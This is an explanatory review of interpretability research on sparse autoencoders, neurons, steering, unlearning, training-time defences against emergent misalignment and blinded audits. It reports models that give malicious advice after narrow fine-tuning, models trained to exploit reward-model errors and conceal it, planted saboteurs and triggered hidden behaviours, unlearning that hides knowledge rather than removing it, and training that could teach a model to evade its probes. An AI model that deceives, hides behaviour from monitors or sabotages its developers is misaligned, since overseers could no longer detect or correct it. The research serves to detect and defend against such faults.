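After their experiments, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They wrote that their own result was disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself. They also cited studies by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. The few successes against baselines mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it "should not be so hard" to find convincing cases. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling failures.

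Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments tested the wrong claim. In his view, they tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few human concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses some of its practical justification. He would have been content if the SAE probes had come a close second, but the clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had missed the concept.

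Marks's objection applies to the probes that used a few features, but less to the probe on the full reconstruction, which had access to everything the SAE had kept and still fell short. That result counts against those SAEs in particular.

Later in 2025, the DeepMind team called its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The researchers start from a safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a concrete task, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. In this approach, SAEs are one tool among several, to use when simpler ones fail.

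Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a related change, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's written reasoning, a simpler method that often lets developers catch misbehaviour, may be getting less effective because newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A tool that inspects activations could therefore be needed later even if it performs worse than this simpler method today.

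### Matching by effect, size and layer

Steering is harder to compare fairly than probing because every method has a strength setting, and a weak intervention usually does less damage than a strong one. Luo and colleagues addressed this problem in July 2026 by comparing SAE features with ordinary steering in several ways, on three Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main experiments measured how far each method reduced refusals of harmful requests. A safety measure should do the opposite, but the test shows how well each method controls the behaviour. A reply counted only if it was harmful and coherent.

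*Matching by effect* means choosing strengths at which both methods change the behaviour equally, then comparing their side effects. If the model gives harmful replies to 15 per cent of requests under either method, the better method is the one that does less damage to the model's other abilities.

*Matching by size* means choosing strengths at which both methods change the activations by the same amount, then comparing their effects. If features are precise controls for a behaviour, a small change to the right features should affect it more than a change of the same size along an ordinary steering direction.

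Size alone can mislead, though, because Luo and colleagues changed SAE features at one layer, while ordinary steering usually spreads its changes over every layer. *Matching by layer* restricts ordinary steering to the SAE's layer to remove this difference. Luo and colleagues also ran a version that limited ordinary steering to directions spanned by the chosen features.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The top row compares the methods at three levels of effect, and the other rows compare them at three sizes of change. Each number is the percentage of harmful replies with SAE features minus the percentage with ordinary steering, so a positive number means the features had the larger effect.

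| What the researchers matched | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | +1.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Size, with ordinary steering at all layers | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| Size and layer | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| Size, layer and available directions | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The differences in the top row are small and within the range of chance, which confirms that the researchers had matched the effects so that they could compare the losses in ability. At the middle level, the model did about as well on both ability tests with SAE features as with ordinary steering. At the high level, it scored about 2 points lower on MMLU and 5 points lower on GSM8K with SAE features.

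The second row looks like good evidence for features. For the same total change to the activations, they had a clearly larger effect, and small and medium changes caused no measurable loss of ability. On this result alone, researchers could have reported that SAE features are more precise controls than ordinary steering.

The result reverses when the methods are matched by layer. At the largest size, ordinary steering worked on 50 per cent of requests and SAE features on 21 per cent, and the features also lowered GSM8K scores by 12 points more. The reversal also held with a second automated judge. SAE features had done better in the earlier comparison largely because ordinary steering was spread across all the layers.

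The last row shows that ordinary steering still did better than switching off the features at the two larger sizes, even when it could use only the features' own directions. So the dictionary contained the directions for an effective intervention, but switching off the features was a poor way to use them.

On the two other large models, SAE features kept a big advantage over ordinary steering at all layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 30 to 38 points. Using ordinary steering more than twice as strongly didn't close the gap. On Gemma 2 27B, features affected 75 per cent of requests and left 98 per cent of replies coherent. The gentlest ordinary steering tested changed the activations about twice as much, but affected only 43 per cent of requests and left 88 per cent of replies coherent.

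But Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the single-layer comparison on these two models. On Gemma 2 9B, all-layer steering was the weaker baseline, and the single-layer comparison overturned the advantage. The advantage on these two models may be real, but all-layer steering may be the weaker baseline here too. Luo and colleagues also couldn't compare the loss of ability on the 27B model, because the compressed version they ran had already lost most of its skill at school mathematics.

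Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones either. Gemma 2 2B scored 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K with the SAE intervention than with ordinary steering of the same size. The gap was far smaller on Gemma 2 9B.

Developers who want a safer model will usually want to add refusals. When Luo and colleagues tested adding refusals, ordinary steering preserved the model's abilities better than SAE features did. The advantage SAE features showed over all-layer steering therefore doesn't extend to the use that matters most for safety.

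### Neurons as a baseline

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several studies in late 2026 re-examined whether single neurons can be interpreted. If they can, they offer a baseline that takes almost no extra work, because every model already has them.

A neuron adds the same direction to the residual stream whenever it is active, scaled by its activation, so it works like a steering direction that the model turns on and off itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. In one Llama model, a neuron is active on two questions with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they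 sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Much of the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons may therefore come from labelling them only by their inputs, which is also a weakness of SAE labels.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reached a similar conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in part of a Qwen model to zero on each token, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Using short descriptions of the neurons, a language model distinguished passages that activated a given neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

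A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but a full account of what a large model does on one token would still involve a huge number of them.

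Some learned features may duplicate neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate the part of a layer containing the neurons, and found that many of their features match a single neuron. The remaining features varied from one training run to another but represented many additional concepts. SAEs trained on the residual stream may not duplicate neurons in this way. Templeton and colleagues found that most of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers.

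### Testing neurons on safety tasks

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks in open models. Shone did the work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron and the words it promotes. This required no labelled examples or further training.

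The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features have much the same weakness, since they also tend to do worse than a probe when labels are available. As steering directions, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also don't need a dictionary with millions of entries, so an SAE has to do clearly better than neurons to be worth training.

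Information about neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 fine-tuned models, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour, without knowing what any of them had learned. It identified the hidden behaviour in 40 per cent of its attempts when it could only read a model's answers, and in 61 per cent when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding information about neurons raised this to 75 per cent.

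The fair estimate of the neurons' contribution is the 14-point difference between the last two figures. The other 21 points came from a simpler tool that also looks inside the model. Looking inside can reveal behaviour that a model's answers don't show. One model had learned to bring up Israeli cuisine only once the year was 2027, but the auditor's prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the answers. The auditor with neuron information still identified it in all three attempts.

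### What low unlearning scores conceal

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. 新智元 reports that some of them scored close to chance on the WMDP questions. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer. On this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

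In 2024, Deeb and Roger recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy in models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not.

These findings also affect how to interpret the clamping experiments on hazardous knowledge, which measured success mainly by multiple-choice scores. A score near chance may only mean that the model no longer picks the right letter. A developer who relies on clamping needs to know whether the model still favours the right answers when someone asks in another way.

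Hiding knowledge can still prevent harm if it keeps the knowledge from people who want it. In this case, neurons were more useful for checking a safety measure than for providing one, because examining them helped to show how the different unlearning methods had lowered the scores. This could not be determined from the scores alone.

### The argument from discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply to most of these comparisons that SAEs were attractive mainly because they might reveal problems nobody thought to look for. They argue that losing to a probe at detecting harmful intent is little evidence about whether SAEs can do this. In the exchange with Marks, the member of the DeepMind team agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

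The argument is reasonable, but simpler methods can also be used for discovery. DeepMind's features revealed the formatting differences between its datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find accidental patterns and wrong labels in their datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. Blinded audits of models with planted problems are a more direct test, and Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a strong competitor in one of them.

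Even if discovery requires looking inside the model, it may not require an SAE. Auditors can also look inside a model without labels by examining its neurons or using a natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of autoencoder to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which an auditor can read directly instead of searching through thousands of feature values.

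If an SAE reveals a problem, the developer can often collect examples of it, train a probe, and use that instead of the SAE. Marks thinks this will sometimes be impossible, and that most of interpretability's value lies in those cases rather than in discovering problems. For example, a model might tell people what it predicts they believe, which usually matches what it represents as true. Examples that distinguish this flattery from honesty would be hard to collect, because a person would have to know when the two differ. If the model has separate features for them, a researcher might tell them apart by reading the features' labels.

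His main example is a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues removed the gender-related features without any labelled data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and that he was now less confident that the method would work on harder ones. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

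Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar. For three tasks with changed inputs, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then tested probes that used only the top-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, using just the top feature raised the probe's score by 0.024 and 0.052, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So labels can help remove misleading features, but the gains here were small.

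A project at the Japanese internet company Rakuten is also a practical counterexample to the claim that SAEs are only for discovery. Rakuten needed to detect personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agents. This is a known problem with clear labels, so SAE features should not help if the claim is right. Because of privacy concerns, Rakuten had to train the detector on invented messages and then use it on real customers' messages. Goodfire, which worked on the project, reported in 2025 that a classifier built on SAE features did better than the alternatives it tested, and cost much less to run than asking a large language model to check every message.

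DeepMind had hoped for this kind of advantage on data that differs from the training examples but did not find it. The type of concept may explain the difference. Names and addresses are concrete and common in ordinary text, so an SAE is likely to have features for them, while harmful intent depends on what the user wants. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. The detector is good evidence that features can be practical in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that they beat a well-tuned probe.

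## Experiments that use features to change what training teaches

Steering at run time protects a model only while the intervention is active. Researchers can instead intervene on a feature during training, then test the finished model without the intervention. If the method works, the developer gets an ordinary model that needs no extra computation to run.

This design needs different baselines, which are other ways to train on the same data, such as mixing in good examples or stopping earlier. A method can also succeed trivially by preventing the model from learning anything from the data, good or bad. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Inoculation Adapters* by training on data that shows a wanted and an unwanted trait together, then checking that the model still learns the wanted one.

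### SHIFT and the biased classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore rely on gender instead of occupation without making any errors on the training data. Its inputs were the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. When tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it got the occupation right in only 62 per cent of cases, while its answers matched the person's gender in 87 per cent.

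Their method, SHIFT, removes the features that the classifier should not use:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. This step left 67 features.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
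3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies while those features stay ablated.

None of these steps requires a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The table gives results on the balanced test, in per cent. The ideal score in the gender column is 50, which is chance level. The last column gives the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

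| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The neurons did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them.

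SHIFT only partly fits the design described above, because the finished classifier still runs with the features ablated. The task was also easy, as Marks later accepted. A person could read all 67 features because the classifier answered only one yes-or-no question, and a general-purpose model would have far more features to read.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Most of the later experiments try to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on bad data from one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding.

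In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause. They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The reasoning model o3-mini showed a similar effect when the researchers rewarded wrong answers in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

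To find the features involved, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared feature values on 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning, and steered with the 1,000 features whose values had risen most. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

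The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a bad one is an easy way to fit training examples of bad advice. The model then behaves badly on every subject, as that character would.

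Later work supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the relevant directions before any bad fine-tuning, then testing them with interventions and matched random controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares several models before and after such training. Most features that changed a lot had no obvious connection to safety. But features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell.

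The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. This further training didn't use the features, so it is a strong baseline for methods that do.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code was trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When a system prompt about coding made the questions resemble the bad training data, misalignment came back on two of the eight questions.

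The features were more useful as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and trained a model on each mixture. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the misalignment test still detected nothing. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. A developer could therefore train a model briefly on a new dataset and check this feature before starting a full training run. Higher activity would suggest a problem in the dataset, but someone would still have to find the bad examples.

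### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. The researchers first choose a few directions that represent an unwanted concept, then remove them from every activation during fine-tuning. Later layers don't receive anything along these directions, so strengthening the concept along them doesn't change the model's predictions or lower the loss. The gradient also has no component along the directions, so training has no signal to strengthen them. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing the directions and the model runs normally.

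According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, with a better trade-off between safety and learning than the alternatives. But CAFT needed an SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features. The paper proposes stopping training early as a simpler option that needs neither, and notes that a developer could use both methods.

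CAFT did less well in a broader comparison by Riché and colleagues, who tested several methods in nine set-ups on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one set-up, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average across the nine set-ups, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than *preventative steering*, which adds the unwanted direction during training. The results varied a lot between set-ups, so the average is only a rough guide.

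### Adding a direction during training

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering in their work on *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as evil or flattery. To find the vector for evil, they ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be helpful. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. They steer the model with this vector at one layer during fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

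Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during training helps keep the model from learning the trait, because training only makes the changes required to fit the data. Suppose that the bad examples fit best when the activations have a component of 5 along the evil direction, and that the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the 5. If the researchers add the 5 themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the component returns to 0 when the researchers remove the vector. If they had added 8, training would have pushed the weights towards producing −3, away from the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation, that the model doesn't need to shift along that direction when the vector is added.

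A prompt can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait to the training data, then leaves the prompt out after training. This is the natural baseline for preventative steering because it applies the same idea without intervening on the activations directly.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using datasets of insecure code and of bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave bad answers on the subject it had trained on, which indicates whether it still learned from the data.

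| Safeguard during training | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| 5 per cent selected safe examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The persona vector nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. It worked far better than the inoculation prompt, although the prompt did work well on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. But the vector also kept the model from learning part of what the data taught. Adding safe examples was almost as effective and didn't have this side effect. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. This method takes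 some preparation but doesn't require features.

On harmless tasks, the persona vector did not reduce performance in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on reading questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, rose from 42 per cent with plain fine-tuning to 49 per cent with the vector. But the vector interfered with reinforcement learning, while the inoculation prompt did not. A smaller Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 per cent on school mathematics without the vector, but stayed at 66 with a weak vector and fell to 38 with a stronger one. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which the vector probably made worse.

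Prompts fail for a different reason: models can't produce some traits on request. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher it had never seen, hoping it would learn French without the cipher. No prompt could make the model write in the cipher, so inoculation prompting did not work. Preventative steering succeeded in two of three set-ups of this type, and the team's own method succeeded in all three. They first train a small set of extra weights to show the unwanted trait, attach those weights while the model learns the task, and then discard them. A random set of weights of the same size had no effect, so the trait itself seems to matter.

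### Penalising features that rise

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use SAE features more directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. They followed OpenAI's procedure to find 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. Some of these features, the set *K*⁺, rise when the model becomes misaligned, and the rest, *K*⁻, fall. For each token, the loss becomes

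$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left[\sum_{i\in K^+}\max(0,\,f_i-f_i^{0})^2+\sum_{i\in K^-}\max(0,\,f_i^{0}-f_i)^2\right]$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength in the model being trained and *f*ᵢ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. A feature in *K*⁺ that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9λ to the loss, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing.

After one pass through a dataset of bad financial advice, 40 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty on 20 features reduced this to 3 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Most of the incoherence disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the one with the penalty. Penalising the same features also worked on six other subjects, where a somewhat weaker penalty cut misalignment by 93 per cent on average. Incoherent answers rose by about 3 percentage points,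 and performance on the trained task fell by 4 per cent. Penalising random features didn't help, and choosing features only by how much they had changed gave little or partial benefit, which is good evidence that the features chosen with steering tests were the right ones.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method also gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompts, preventative steering or a general penalty for departing from the original model. However, Kaczér and colleagues, Riché and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu each ranked their own method highest. They used different datasets and models, and nobody has compared the three methods with one another. All three comparisons suggest that training can prevent most emergent misalignment, but they don't show that using features is the best way to do it.

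### Starting safety training from SAE features

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAILS, a method meant to teach a model safe behavior, whereas the methods above try to stop it from learning something bad. SAILS builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights **W** fixed and training two small matrices whose product **BA** is added to them. The columns of **B** determine the directions in which **BA** can change a layer's output.

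SAILS uses an SAE to choose the starting columns of **B**. The researchers compare feature values on safe and unsafe answers, take the features that differ most, and reduce their decoder directions to a few perpendicular directions, which they use as the columns. They then fine-tune on about 11,500 safe answers to attempts to provoke harm. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. Ability is the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where 1 is perfect.

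| Method | Safe replies (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 34.0 | 0.41 |
| Safety prompt | 94.2 | 20.2 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 92.2 | 19.7 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 92.4 | 20.3 | 0.35 |
| SAILS | 99.6 | 13.1 | 0.40 |
| Developer's own safety-trained version | 98.2 | 13.0 | 0.57 |

SAILS beat ordinary LoRA on safety and kept more of the model's ability. Results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar. But the comparison did not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused almost everything could also score 99.6 per cent on safety.

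The SAE's contribution is uncertain too. In these results, training starts from the safety directions but can then move away from them. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the activations of Gemma 2 2B within those directions, safe replies fell slightly, from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent. To test the method's parts, they compared the SAE starting point with LoRA's usual one. Comparing it with random directions of equal size would show whether the choice of features matters.

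Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that SAEs find safety directions better than raw activations do. It assumes that safety depends on *r* directions and that the method without an SAE uses only the difference between two averages. That difference is a single direction, so it misses the other *r* − 1 no matter how much data there is. The proof is correct about that method, but it doesn't cover methods that extract several directions from raw activations.

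### Features as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and some qualities take a lot of work to score. To check a long answer for false claims, a grader has to search the web for each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, and reduced this work by computing scores from the model's own activations. Their "features" are the outputs of probes rather than features from an SAE.

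One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model can keep, withdraw or correct it. Another pair of probes, trained to imitate the judgements of a larger model with web search, scores the withdrawal or correction. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent, but most of this reduction depends on steps that continue after training. The probes still flag claims, and the system generates 32 possible corrections and picks the best. Inserting corrections into the answer accounts for 35 of the 58 points, partly because the model writes more carefully once they appear there, and the corrections themselves account for another 13. The trained model on its own made 10 per cent fewer false claims, which is the figure to compare with the other experiments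 in this section.

That smaller improvement seems real. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vaguer. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points, and its scores on nine other benchmarks hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on scoring with the probes during the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using the larger model with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

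### Whether training teaches a model to hide

Training on any internal signal faces a well-known objection. If training rewards a model when a deception probe detects nothing, it can make the model honest, but it can also change how the model represents deception so that the probe misses it. The model would then still deceive people, and the developer could no longer use the probe to detect it. This would be worse than keeping the probe out of training and using it only to monitor the model.

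The longer training runs in BLOCK-EM show how this can happen. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model. The cause was therefore at that layer or earlier, but the misalignment no longer depended mainly on the 20 penalised features, so an alarm based on them would probably have missed it. A new search found other features that could steer the misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. However, a developer would have to know something was wrong before repeating the search.

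Prasad and colleagues reply that the danger depends on which model's activations the probe reads. In their experiment, the model being trained writes the text, but the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes that text. Because the copy is frozen, training can't change how it represents a given text. The model could still learn to write text that fools the probes, so a separate score also requires the text to be clear and on topic. After training, the reward probes identified good corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, which suggests that the model had not learned to hide anything from them. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

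They also did not use the probes that flag false claims to compute the reward. A developer can do the same with SAE features by training on some and reserving others for checks. This gives less protection if the two groups of features respond to the same directions, because training that changes one group will probably change the other.

The objection applies less to preventative steering, which doesn't reward the model for a low reading. The added vector already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts little pressure on the model to represent it elsewhere. The objection applies more to CAFT, which removes the trait from the chosen directions. Training on the bad data still rewards the trait, and can reintroduce it along any direction the researchers missed.

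## Blinded audits of models with planted problems

A developer can only steer or train against a fault after finding it. Researchers call the search for unknown faults *auditing*, and defenders of SAEs have higher hopes for this use than for any other.

Audits of ordinary models are hard to score because nobody has a full list of their faults. If an auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine, or the auditor may have missed something. To avoid this problem, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model. Auditors who don't know what the fault is investigate the model and submit a report, and the first team checks whether they identified it. Researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps by repeating the audit with and without it.

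A complete test also needs models without planted problems, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a faulty one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent together audit three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit raises a false alarm. The larger trials described below used only faulty models.

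### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model then put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To succeed, auditors had to find the single motive behind these habits.

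Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the planted problem. The teams used several methods, including SAEs. But four results can't show how much each method contributed, especially since teams differ in skill and nobody can repeat the audit without already knowing the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can play any number of times. An agent that could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools won 13 per cent of its games and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Anthropic developed the agents on this same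 game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that excluded them. The first SAE may therefore have been largely a complicated way to search the training data. That is of limited use to a developer who can search the data directly, and it might not help if the fault doesn't come from any particular documents.

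### Reading the motive from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser *V* turns an activation **x** into a short text, and the reconstructor *R* tries to turn the text back into the activation. Training minimises the average of

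$$L=\lVert \mathbf{x}-R(V(\mathbf{x}))\rVert^2$$

If *R* can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must carry much of the activation's information. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of an activation and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

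This loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

The descriptions still contain false statements. Given the first line of a poem about a carrot, one NLA quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Statements were more reliable when they described the general subject rather than specific details, and when they recurred on several tokens. But the researchers could only check statements about the text the model was reading. Auditors mainly want to know how the model interprets that text, and they can't check statements about its interpretation against the text itself.

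In the new version of the game, the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and read a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

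The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents' reports never cited a feature for the motive behind those habits. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to the motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

An NLA helped agents who could search all the training data, but not agents who could search only the general training text, where the invented documents were. Agents with only the general text did well without an NLA. They even did better than agents with all the data, who assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

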